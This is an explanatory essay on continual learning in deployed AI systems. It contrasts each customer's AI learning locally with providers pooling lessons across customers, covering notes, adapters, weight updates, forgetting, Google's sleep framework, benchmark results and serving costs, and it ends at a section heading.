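# Giving every deployed AI the ability to learn versus pooling what they learn across customers

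## What is the difference between giving every AI the ability to learn and pooling what each one learns?

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system is deployed. Most AI models do very little of it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. During training, the developer adjusts these weights until the model behaves usefully. After release, the weights stay the same however long a customer uses the model, unless the developer ships a new version.

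Some products remember things about their users without changing the model's weights. Transformer, an AI news outlet, explains in *Teaching AI to learn* that these products store information from past chats in a separate database and look it up later, much as they would open an attached file. According to law professor Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), as of December 2025 no lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use the way a brain does.

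AI labs are trying to build AI that keeps learning after it is deployed. If they succeed, they will have to decide whether to share what it learns from one customer with others. Suppose an AI at a law firm works out a better way to read a certain kind of contract. The lesson could stay at that firm, or the AI's provider could pass it on to every other customer. Learning within one firm and pooling lessons across customers require different engineering and different permissions, so one could well arrive years before the other.

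An instance is one running copy of a model, and a provider's fleet is all the instances it has in use at a given time. A business customer usually gets a tenant, a walled-off part of the provider's shared service that may contain one instance or thousands. Every customer starts from the same base model, whose weights are fixed. Data isolation is the set of contractual and technical barriers that keep one customer's data away from other customers and out of the provider's general training.

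An AI system learns when using it leaves a lasting change in the system that improves its later work. In an AI agent (a language model with software around it that lets it carry out tasks), that change can be in any of five places: the model's weights; the context window, which is the text the model can read while it works; a memory bank outside the model, from which the agent retrieves old notes; the scaffold, which is the program that decides when to call the model and what to show it; or the tools the agent can use. For example, a coding agent has learned something if it writes "start the database before running the tests" in a file and reads the file next time.

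Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes often about continual learning, doubts that written notes are enough. His August 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes a line of saxophone students who each play once, write notes for the next student and leave. Patel argues that however long the line, no student will play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain. He may be right, and this matters a good deal for how strong continual learning can get. But the question of who learns from whom is the same whether a lesson is stored as text or as changes to a model's weights.

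It is easy to confuse sharing memory between instances with sharing it between customers. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studied agents with fixed weights that store lessons from the feedback they get at work. The lessons also helped other models, so an organisation could give one agent's experience to any of its agents. If a bank runs five thousand instances that all read from one memory store, it is sharing on a large scale, but this is still local learning because the results stay within one customer. Pooling begins only when someone combines the experience of several customers, or what their AIs have learned from it, into something that all of them use.

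### The two steps in notation

Suppose the provider ships two things to every customer. One is the base model, written θ₀, which stands for the released weights. The other is an update rule, U: the learning algorithm, or the procedure that turns experience into a lasting change. Number the tenants from 1 to m, and write Dᵢ for the experience that builds up inside tenant i, such as the documents its instances read, the tasks they attempt and the corrections they get from staff. Local learning is then

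sᵢ = U(θ₀, Dᵢ)

where sᵢ is the learned state of tenant i. It may consist of notes, memory entries, changed weights, or adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that sit on top of the fixed ones (*Teaching AI to learn* compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook). In words: take the base model, run the learning procedure on what happened at customer i, and the result is customer i's own version of the AI. The brackets contain nothing from any other customer.

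Pooling is a further operation, P:

θ₁ = P(θ₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₘ)

P takes the base model and the learned states of all m tenants and returns one new shared model, θ₁, which the provider can ship to everyone as the next base model. (P could also return a shared memory bank and leave the weights unchanged.) A provider can have U without having P, because someone still has to work out how to combine m sets of lessons, some of which will contradict each other.

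The closest published notation comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents improve over a series of related work assignments. It treats learning one update at a time:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts updates, not customers, and eₙ is the experience available for that update. The symbol s is narrower than in the formulas above, since it covers only what the agent keeps outside its weights. When the weights θ are frozen, each update changes only s. The single U in the notation for tenants stands for a long series of these updates. But the benchmark's formula describes one learner and has no term for what other learners found out, so applying it to a million tenants would describe a million agents learning separately.

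U turns one model into many, and P combines them back into one. Wilf-Townsend noted that if models develop according to how each person uses them, there will be at least as many models as users, and rules that treat a model as a finished product will no longer have a finished product to apply to. The provider keeps some control. It chooses when to turn on local learning for a customer (the moment of activation), and it can limit how far U may move a system from the version it tested before release (a bounded update).

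### Each step can happen without the other

Since U and P are separate operations, a provider can run either, both or neither.

| | No pooling | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| **No local learning** | A chatbot with fixed weights that keeps nothing between sessions | A coding model that its maker retrains centrally on users' sessions and ships to everyone |
| **Local learning** | A company's AI that learns that company's business and shares nothing outside it | Agents that keep their own users' lessons and also draw on a common store |

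The AI researcher Stephanie Chan gives an example of local learning without pooling in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026). She imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the company and its business and updates every minute, and she asks her audience whether this seems realistic. The technical pieces already exist at a small scale. *LOCAL* (2026) presents software that lets an agent on a single graphics processor serve its user and update its own adapter at the same time, so Dᵢ never leaves the customer's machine. The motive is privacy, because people who run a model on their own hardware to keep their data private would lose much of the benefit if the agent had to send records of its work to a remote trainer.

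Local learning can also run on a provider's servers. *CLaaS* (2026), short for continual learning as a service, puts the learning behind an ordinary chat interface. The system collects records of an agent's live work in a buffer and trains on them in the background, while the customer's software keeps making the same calls as before. This is roughly what U would look like as a product feature. The same system could presumably train on one customer's records, which would be local learning, or on every customer's, which would be pooling.

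Pooling without local learning is already a commercial practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on real use. Cursor serves one version of the model, collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions with it, and converts users' reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts the weights, tests the new version to catch anything that got worse, and deploys it. A full round takes about five hours. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

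No instance of Composer learns anything between rounds of this process. A programmer who corrects it at ten in the morning gets no benefit at eleven. By the evening there may be a new version, in which that correction is one among an enormous number. In the notation, there are no learned states to merge, so P works on the raw experience instead:

θ₁ = P(θ₀, D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ)

Some people would not call pooling continual learning. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* gives the example of Anthropic collecting successful sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, and including them in the training of a new model each month, and does not count this as continual learning. That seems right if the test is whether the deployed AI learns from its own work, though a customer who finds the product better every month may not care much about the distinction. The line between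 pooling and local learning is also not fixed. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would bring its approach closer to local learning.

In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ShareMem, a memory system that separates individual learning from pooling. Each user has their own agent. One operator updates that user's store of experience, and another merges the updates worth keeping into a pool that every agent can read, while personal preferences stay with the user. Because the operators are separate, Hu and colleagues could compare agents with no memory, with local memory only, and with both local and shared memory. On Mind2Web, a test of navigating real websites, the average across four language models was 36.0% of steps correct without memory, 43.3% with local memory and 46.5%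 with both.

Those figures show that the two gains can be measured separately. They are a poor guide to the relative size of the gains elsewhere, because the test removed from each user's local store any experience of the website being tested, which a real user would be most likely to have. ShareMem also pools written procedures between users who might be colleagues in one organisation, which is much easier than merging the altered weights of AIs that work for rival companies.

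### What isolation would and would not block

Patel's essay is unusual because he admits to treating the two steps as one. He writes that he is "glossing over" the difference between updating one user's weights and pooling all the diverged copies back into the main model. He grants that pooling may be the harder technical problem but asserts, without argument, that "in due time that too will be solved."

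Some of Patel's predictions require only that each AI can learn, while another requires labs to pool what the AIs learn. He expects AI minds to become more varied as they go through different experiences, and he expects customers to find it hard to switch providers once their AI has months of context on their organisation. Local learning is enough for both, and regular pooling would probably reduce the variety. He also expects a leading lab to pull further ahead because heavier use makes its model smarter, which requires the lab to collect what its AIs learn from customers. Patel doesn't separate the two steps clearly, but he doesn't need to, since he expects both. He describes how labs might get permission to train on customers' sessions by subsidising those who agree and denying their best models to those who refuse.

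Suppose customers refuse to share what their AIs learn. The notation suggests that data isolation would then block P but not U, which is the claim to be tested. If it holds, the common expectation that isolation would slow the whole upgrade, because the provider could not gather its AIs' experience, is wrong. P needs material from several tenants in one place, which isolation exists to prevent. U needs only θ₀, which every customer already has, and Dᵢ, which is already inside the tenant. If the provider developed U on its own data, the algorithm also carries no customer's secrets. A provider that found a much better update rule could therefore ship it to all its customers in a single release, and each customer's AI would start to learn alone with isolation still in place. The outcome might be a simultaneous jump, a large rise in capability across most of the fleet within a short time, even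 if no company had agreed to share anything.

The logic holds, but the symbols leave out most of what would decide the matter in practice. For example, it is unclear whether isolation stops pooling but leaves local learning intact. Contracts differ in what they forbid, and strict terms might rule out training on a customer's data even for that customer's own benefit, which would restrict U as well. On the other hand, a provider might be able to measure how well U works, and improve it, without reading any customer's documents.

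A single release would give every customer's AI the capacity to learn at once, but the AIs would not necessarily improve at once. On the day of activation Dᵢ is empty, unless the customer has kept records of earlier work for U to process. With nothing to learn from, U returns θ₀, and the AI is no better than it was the day before. For capability to jump everywhere at once, the AIs would have to learn quickly and at a similar pace, and most customers would have to switch the feature on at around the same time. Cost could also widen the differences between customers. Patel reckons that a separate set of weights runs efficiently only when thousands of requests use it together, so one person's private copy might be a hundred times less efficient to run, while a large company's copy would lose little efficiency. Notes and small adapters should largely avoid that problem.

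The claim depends most on the strength of local learning. Each sᵢ depends only on Dᵢ. If U needs millions of sessions before it produces much, it may transform a multinational bank's AI but do almost nothing for an accountant with two employees. And if most of the value comes from merging what the whole fleet has learned, as in scenarios where pooled experience sets off an intelligence explosion, a barrier that stops only P stops most of what people are worried about. But if a good update rule can achieve a lot with a few weeks of one customer's work, isolation slows the AIs' improvement much less.

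## How does an AI learn from one customer's work alone, and how much does it gain?

Suppose an AI at a law firm reviews a supply contract and misses an uncapped indemnity, a promise by the firm's client to cover the other side's losses without limit. A lawyer corrects it, writing that this client never accepts uncapped indemnities and that the other side tends to hide them in the schedules at the back. The first point is a fact about one client, but finding hidden indemnities is closer to a skill, because a clause can work as an indemnity without using the word.

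The AI can store what it learns as a note in a text file, as an adapter trained on the firm's data, or as a change to the model's main weights. All three count as local learning if the result stays in the firm's tenant. They differ in what the AI is likely to forget and in how easily someone can undo a mistake.

### Notes

The provider ships the same model as before, along with software that lets it write files and read them later. After the correction, the AI writes a note such as "Client never accepts uncapped indemnities; check the schedules." The software puts this note into the context window at the start of the next review. The file stays with the firm. If the lawyer finds the note is wrong, she can edit or delete it, though she may also have to check any other notes the AI based on it.

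The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* divides such notes into short memories, which are always in the model's context window, and longer documentation, which the model looks up when needed. The essay gives a rough estimate in which the window holds 1 million tokens, a task uses 500,000 of them, and each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories. Ten tasks a day would fill the remaining space in 50 days. By then the provider might have released a new model that could compress the old notes. The numbers are made up and probably pessimistic. At 1,000 tokens of new memories a day, the space would last more than a year.

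The AI forgets whatever it doesn't write down, and older models chose poorly what to write. Anthropic tested this with the video game Pokémon Red, in which players win badges as they progress. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), two Claude models each got a folder to write in. After about ten thousand steps, the older model, Sonnet 3.7, had filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. Sonnet 3.7 recorded things that soon went out of date, and at one point it spent 17 consecutive steps creating and deleting files. Fable 5 mostly recorded what it couldn't read off the screen, such as the strategies it had tried. But Fable 5 is a much better model in general, so the badges don't show how much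 the notes helped.

A wrong note can be worse than no note. Later in the game, Claude recorded that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west, so whenever it left the building it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. The researchers then ran a process Anthropic calls dreaming, in which the model, between sessions, checks its notes against the full log of what happened and corrects them. With the corrected note, Claude reached the city in just under two thousand steps. This was one episode in one game, but a wrong note about a client could plausibly mislead a model in the same way. Anthropic has also offered dreaming to some developers as a research preview. These developers can let memory changes take effect automatically or review them first, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces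 “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*.

### Adapters

An adapter stores the lesson as numbers. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large grids of weights. The best-known kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a grid W as it is and adds the product of two thin grids, A and B:

W′ = W + AB

Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A has only 16 columns and B only 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

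Here the provider ships the base model and a training procedure, and the firm keeps the adapter and the data used to train it. One correction is too little to train on, so a person or a program has to turn it into many examples, such as contracts with indemnities in odd places and the comments a careful lawyer would make on them. Engram, a startup that trains a separate adapter for each team, treats this as one of its main problems. Its co-founder Jessy Lin says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning* that the company has to work out how to turn raw documents and conversations into a useful training signal. Her co-founder, Dan Biderman, adds that Engram needs direct access to a model's weights. A customer of a closed model therefore can't train an adapter this way without the provider's help.

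Switching off the adapter restores the base model exactly. Removing one lesson is harder, because no single number in A or B holds the rule about indemnities. The firm would have to retrain the adapter without that lesson or go back to an earlier saved version. The base model's knowledge stays intact in W, but the AI may still get worse at other work while the adapter is on. Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers, told the technology writer Lorica that its early LoRA models got better at the tasks it trained them for and worse at others (*What I learned from companies training their own models*, 2026).

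### Changes to the main weights

In the third case the provider gives the firm its own complete copy of the model, and learning can change any weight in it. The firm keeps this whole private model, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes. The firm can undo an update by going back to a saved copy, but it then loses everything the AI has learned since. Removing one fact from the weights without damaging the rest remains an open research problem, as Search Engine Journal points out.

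This kind of learning also carries the greatest risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses proficiency at old tasks by learning new ones (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Training on contracts moves each weight in whatever direction reduces mistakes on contracts. If the training data contains no tax questions, the calculation doesn't measure whether the model is getting worse at tax. *Nested Learning* (2025), the paper behind that announcement, treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to give something up to make room for new information.

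Researchers have three older families of remedies, which IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists as replay, regularisation and added capacity. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. Regularisation makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for old tasks. In elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, the model minimises

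L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

where L_new measures mistakes on the new task, θⱼ* is the old value of weight j, Fⱼ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third family leaves the old weights alone and gives the model new ones to learn with.

A newer approach uses the model as its own teacher. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) cites one example, Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). At the law firm, the teacher might be the model with the lawyer's correction in its prompt, and the student the same model without it. The student reviews a contract, and training moves the probability it gives each word towards the probability the teacher would have given. Eventually the student behaves as if the correction were in its prompt. Because the student trains on its own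 writing, this should disturb its other abilities less than imitating somebody else's text would. However, the paper also cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which self-distillation on maths problems cut performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%.

### How far an update can move the system

A bounded update can move a customer's copy only so far from the version the provider tested before release, while an unbounded update has no such limit. It also matters whether an update is legible, meaning that a person can read it and understand what the AI has learned, or opaque, meaning that it consists of numbers nobody can interpret directly.

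People can read the notes, at least for now. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to write better memories, with a penalty for length, and warns that this might lead them to write dense text that people find hard to read. A provider can limit the notes' length, and it knows that they act through a model it has tested, but neither limits the AI's behaviour much. A single line, such as "approve every contract from this supplier", can change what the AI does across hundreds of reviews.

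Adapters and changes to the main weights are opaque. A provider could bound them by requiring

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the copy's current weights and ε for the greatest distance allowed from the released weights, θ₀. It is easy to bound the wrong distance here. Suppose each nightly update can move the weights by at most δ from where they were the day before. After n nights they may have moved by nδ, so a small nightly limit allows a large change over a year. To bound the total, the provider has to measure from θ₀ every time. LoRA's small size doesn't solve this either, because the thin grids restrict the kinds of change an adapter can make but leave the numbers in them free to grow. And since a small change in the right weights can alter behaviour a great deal, a provider would ideally limit the change in what the AI does, which is harder to check because nobody can test every possible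 input.

### Hope and the sleep framework

Google's recent work is the most detailed public attempt to let a language model change its own weights during use. It starts from the difference between two kinds of memory in an ordinary model. The attention layers, which relate each word in the context to the others, adapt to every new word but keep nothing once the context ends. The feedforward layers hold most of what the model learned in training and never change after release.

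Hope, the design that *Nested Learning* introduced, puts a range of speeds in between. It replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks:

yₜ = MLPₖ(… MLP₂(MLP₁(xₜ)) …)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, yₜ is the output, and each MLP is one feedforward block. Each block keeps its weights fixed for its own interval while error signals build up, then applies them all in one update. *Language Models Need Sleep* gives an example with three blocks that update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. At the law firm, the fastest block would learn from the lawyer's correction soon after she made it, and the slowest would change much later, using the error signals from its whole interval.

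Google tested Hope on fairly small models. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest version trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text. In the experiments closest to current products, the researchers took Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, replaced its feedforward layers with chains of blocks and trained it on a further 15 billion tokens. They then gave it material on two languages it had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that relied on its context window lost most of its skill when it had to learn both. Hope, with three speeds of memory, translated almost as well as when it had to learn only one.

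Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's magazine that these results do not resolve the problem of forgetting. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results. *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction with only 30.6 million parameters, reports that Google has published neither the code nor the weights.

Hope passes knowledge from fast blocks to slow ones while the model works, and the slow blocks eventually run out of capacity. The sleep framework adds a period in which the model takes no new input. This period begins whenever a fast block is due for an update, because the update could overwrite what the block recently learned. The first stage, consolidation, has three steps.

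1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher. The student is the model with the fast block's new weights and the small addition. Training changes only the addition, until the student behaves like the teacher.
3. The system applies the fast block's update, clears the small additions that the fast block had received in earlier sleeps, and switches on the new one in the slower block.

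Training in the second step has two parts. The student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher would have given each word. It also sees the beginning of a passage that the teacher wrote, tries to continue it, and earns a reward for matching the teacher's meaning and wording. The combined objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

(1 − α) × (reward for imitation) − α × (difference from the teacher's probabilities)

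where α sets the balance. Behrouz and colleagues added the imitation part because students that had absorbed the teacher's knowledge often failed to use it.

In the second stage, also called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. This has little in common with Anthropic's dreaming, which tidies notes. While the model writes, the system brings in randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the pieces that seem likely to teach the model most, plus a few at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test, the system rewards the model for writing that piece. Somebody has to supply the test, which for the law firm might be a set of old contracts with the problem clauses already marked.

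Dreaming accounted for most of the improvement when Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could learn facts from passages of text. They trained the model on the passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. They compared the results with SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material.

| Training | Correct after 1 passage | Correct after 200 passages |
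|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| On the passages alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Training on the text alone taught the model almost nothing. A firm that trained its AI directly on its memos might gain just as little, unless the AI first rewrote them in many different ways. Even the best version got more than half the questions wrong, and a model that could read the passage while answering would presumably do far better.

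The gains in mathematics were smaller. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult American school competition, Qwen3-8B (an open model with 8 billion parameters) rose from 73.8% to 79.2% with consolidation. On the 2025 edition it rose by less than one point, to 69.0%. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reached 76.4% on the 2024 edition and 68.1% on the 2025 edition. On a set of visual puzzles, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 80% after sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but the final test had only 8 puzzles, and the researchers had filtered out those that seemed beyond the model.

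Sleep also did very well at finding and combining facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens, whereas GPT-4 failed beyond about 256,000. The comparison is uneven because the sleep model was trained for the task and GPT-4 wasn't. All the small models, including the sleep model, did much worse without such training.

In the sleep experiments, models remembered less when the slowest block updated more often. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports the opposite for the original Hope, so it is unclear how stable the deepest memory should be, and therefore how far a provider should let these systems drift.

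Google described the framework again in a blog post on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal, in its account of the post, noted that the model works within a fixed architecture under training rules that people set, whatever social media made of it. Google gave no computing cost for a sleep cycle and no plans for a product, and nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The model also learned its new facts from documents, which are much tidier than a working day at a law firm. (Another 2026 paper with the same title, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, in *Language Models Need Sleep*, covers a different method, which stores recent context in a set of persistent, quickly updated weights before clearing it from the model's working memory.)

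### How much one stream of experience teaches

The broadest comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from a team based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B, with the same computing budget for each method within each test. They gave the methods material in stages and tested the model on all the stages after each one. Rᵢⱼ is the score on stage j after training on stage i. Comparing Rₖₖ, the score on stage k just after learning it, with the final score on that stage shows how much the model forgot. Comparing Rₖ₋₁,ₖ with R₀ₖ, the base model's score, shows whether earlier lessons helped with stage k before the model reached it.

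Two of the methods changed only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. ACE (agentic context engineering) maintains a playbook of advice and adds, keeps or drops one entry at a time. Both learned fast and then lost much of what they had gained. When the model moved from tool use to finance questions, GEPA raised its finance score by almost 40%, but after the next stage, on biology, that score fell nearly back to where it had started. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above the base model's. But the researchers had altered SDFT to use the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so this wasn't quite a test of the original method.

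SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers tested the model on 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO had the best balance between learning new facts and keeping old ones. But it got worse in a third test, where the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise. The feedback in that test was mostly noise.

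A law firm's AI has to learn a new area of law without forgetting an old one, update a rule when a client changes its policy, and cope with partners who disagree about what a good contract looks like. No single method handled all three cases well. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, and the researchers warn that the ranking of methods might change with larger models.

In the researchers' most realistic test, an agent used a copy of Gmail to carry out chains of instructions, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a particular email. With an ACE playbook drawn from earlier attempts, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model completed none without training and 40.0% after the researchers trained its weights on successful examples. Both methods helped at every length, though hardly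 any agent finished the ten-step chains. The smaller model learned from a stronger agent's examples, whereas a law firm's AI would have to learn from its own mistakes and whatever corrections people made.

A gain of 14 points is useful, and it is larger than the 7 points that purely local memory added in the ShareMem experiments, which used a different task and different models. But neither gain seems large enough to turn an average assistant into an expert. These studies cover short streams of experience, and nobody has published a comparable test of what a leading model learns from a year inside one company.

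Thomson Reuters offers some evidence from a real business, though the company is reporting on itself and has a product to sell. After the disappointing LoRA models, it trained an open version of Qwen on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other material. It also had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, and tests that could detect whether the model was getting worse outside the law. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Lorica that the whole two-year effort cost about $40 million. The model now handles 5 to 10% of the work that AI models do inside CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large collections of contracts. So training on one organisation's data can produce a useful model, but this one took about 30 scientists and engineers to build and did not learn on the job.

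### Are notes enough?

People who work on continual learning disagree about whether an AI has to change its weights to learn a job. The best-known argument that it does is Patel's analogy of saxophone students who leave each other notes and never learn to play. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that reading notes probably lets a model recombine ideas it already has, whereas changing its weights could let it form new ones. Lin argues that a model won't get very far if it has to look up every basic fact before it can take the next step, so it needs to absorb some facts to build more complex ideas. If they are right, the lawyer's note would help the AI catch indemnities that look like ones it already recognises, but the AI would still miss unfamiliar ones.

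*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues the opposite. On its first day at a firm, it says, an AI mostly lacks information, which fits in notes, and providers already make models more intelligent by releasing a new one every few months. Weight updates would probably not achieve much, according to the essay, because a month of work at one firm is very little data to train on. A model with notes still becomes no more intelligent until the next release, but the essay argues that people are similar, since adults keep gaining knowledge and skills after their ability to reason about new problems has stopped improving.

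Patel's example seems to prove less than he wants, because his students have never touched a saxophone, whereas an AI arrives at a law firm having already read a vast number of contracts. It is more like a professional saxophonist who joins an unfamiliar band for one night. She would probably do fine with the previous player's written notes, even if they looked useless to a beginner.

The expert has much less of an advantage if the work is unlike anything she has done before. C3 AI, a business software company, has its own system for writing programs, which doesn't appear in public training data. By its own account, as Lorica reports it, models that could look things up in C3 AI's documents passed 11% of its internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools brought leading models to around 60%, but each answer took about two minutes. C3 AI wasn't satisfied with these results, so it decided to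 train its own models. Although C3 AI designed the tests itself, the results show that models with fixed weights can pass more than half of the tests in an unfamiliar system if they have the right tools.

On the published evidence, notes look better for learning facts, and updating weights may turn out better for learning skills. Few tests compare the two fairly, so it is hard to be more definite. In the Gmail experiment, for example, the model with the playbook was four times the size of the one that learned through its weights. Models have also got better at writing notes, so older results probably understate how well notes can work.

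Notes remain usable when the provider releases a new base model, because the firm can give the new model its old files. An adapter works only with the weights it was trained with, so the firm has to train a new one from its records. A fully customised model also has to be retrained. C3 AI has repeated its training process across five generations as better open models came out. A customer that has trained a lot of knowledge into its AI's weights may therefore have to choose between a model that knows the business and a newer, more capable one.

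### What separate weights cost to run

The remaining obstacle is the cost of running a different model for every customer. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than doing the arithmetic for a single user. Providers therefore serve many users at once, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each of them.

Write M for the time it takes to read the weights, c for the time the arithmetic takes per sequence (one stream of text that the model is generating), and B for the number of sequences in the batch. If reading and arithmetic overlap, the time per token for each sequence is roughly

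max(M/B, c)

Until the batch size B reaches M/c, the first term dominates, and doubling the number of sequences halves the cost of each. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that the best batch for a model like DeepSeek V3 is above 2,400 sequences.

If a firm has its own weights, only its own staff and agents can fill the batch. By this formula, a firm that keeps 240 sequences going would pay about ten times the efficient price per token. Someone working alone would pay 2,400 times as much, though Patel puts that figure at 100 times or more. The gap probably arises because DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so the chip doesn't have to read all of them for a lone user. Few individuals would pay either price, but a bank with thousands of agents working all day could fill its batches.

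Hope in its current form would be among the most expensive designs to offer to every customer, because almost all of its weights can change during a session. Adapters are much cheaper because the chip reads the large grid W once for everybody and then adds each customer's small AB. Notes let all customers share the whole model, but the AI has to reread them for each new task, so longer notes cost more. Biderman claims that a model trained on a team's data can use 100 tokens to answer some questions that would take the best ordinary models 100,000. He sells this kind of training and offers no test results in the interview, but a firm with very many notes might well save money by moving some of them into weights.

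*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects companies to be among the first buyers of continually updated models, trained on their code, internal documents and staff messages. It compares such a model with a senior engineer, who can cost more than $200,000 a year. A large company could justify paying that much for its own weights, but an accountant with two employees will probably have to make do with notes or a small adapter.

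## What does pooling across customers add?

An accountant with two employees gives an AI little to learn from. The AI sees a few dozen sets of accounts a year and gets a handful of corrections, and other firms' AIs have probably already made most of its mistakes. If the provider could combine what all its customers' AIs learn, the accountant's AI would start with lessons from thousands of firms. Some people think this would matter far more than anything one AI could learn alone.

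### The case that pooling is the decisive step

In June 2025 Patel wrote that once AI can learn as people do, there might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if nobody improved the algorithms further (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). In this scenario, copies of one model take jobs throughout the economy, each copy learns its own job, and the provider merges the lessons into one model that can do all the jobs. This doesn't require AI systems to design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, as an intelligence explosion usually does.

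The argument relies on copying what one AI learns directly into another. Two copies of a neural network have the same weights in the same places, so a provider can send whatever one copy learns to the other in seconds, as a list of numbers. A person has to describe or demonstrate a skill to pass it on, and much of it gets lost. Combining what two AIs have learned is harder than sending it. If a provider overwrites a doctor's AI with everything a lawyer's AI has learned, it gets two copies of the lawyer's AI. To get one AI that knows both jobs, it has to combine two different sets of changes to the same weights.

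Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in an interview in November 2025. Sutskever had compared a superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel suggested that a model whose copies learned every job and then combined their lessons would in effect be superintelligent. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, but he doubted that one company's AI would end up doing everything. He expects competition to push AI companies to specialize, because a company that has spent heavily on becoming excellent at litigation is hard to catch, and its rivals would rather do something else. Patel objected that one company could put an instance in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that things wouldn't go that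 way.

By December Patel had become more cautious. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents go out to work and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs them in batches. But he expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He guesses that the gains might follow a power law in the number of instances, k. If, for example, errors fell in proportion to k^(−0.1), each tenfold increase in k would cut them by about a fifth. Going from a thousand instances to a million would halve them, which is a big improvement but takes a thousand times as many customers.

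*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the best argument that AI companies need their customers' experience. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception because the work itself is text, but nobody has published a comparable archive of how people close a funding round. Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, since the missing data depends on how real customers and competitors react. So a lab that wants its model to do everything has to deploy it widely and persuade customers to share what happens.

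If Reed is right that skills come one at a time, through practice, and carry over poorly from one job to another, pooling may be the only way for one model to become good at every job. But a model that combined the lessons of a million workplaces would then be no better at each job than the AI that learned it there. This would be very useful to a company with an unfamiliar job to fill, but a firm whose own AI already knew the work would gain little. For pooling to lead to an intelligence explosion, learning some jobs would have to make the AI better at others.

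### Training centrally on everyone's work
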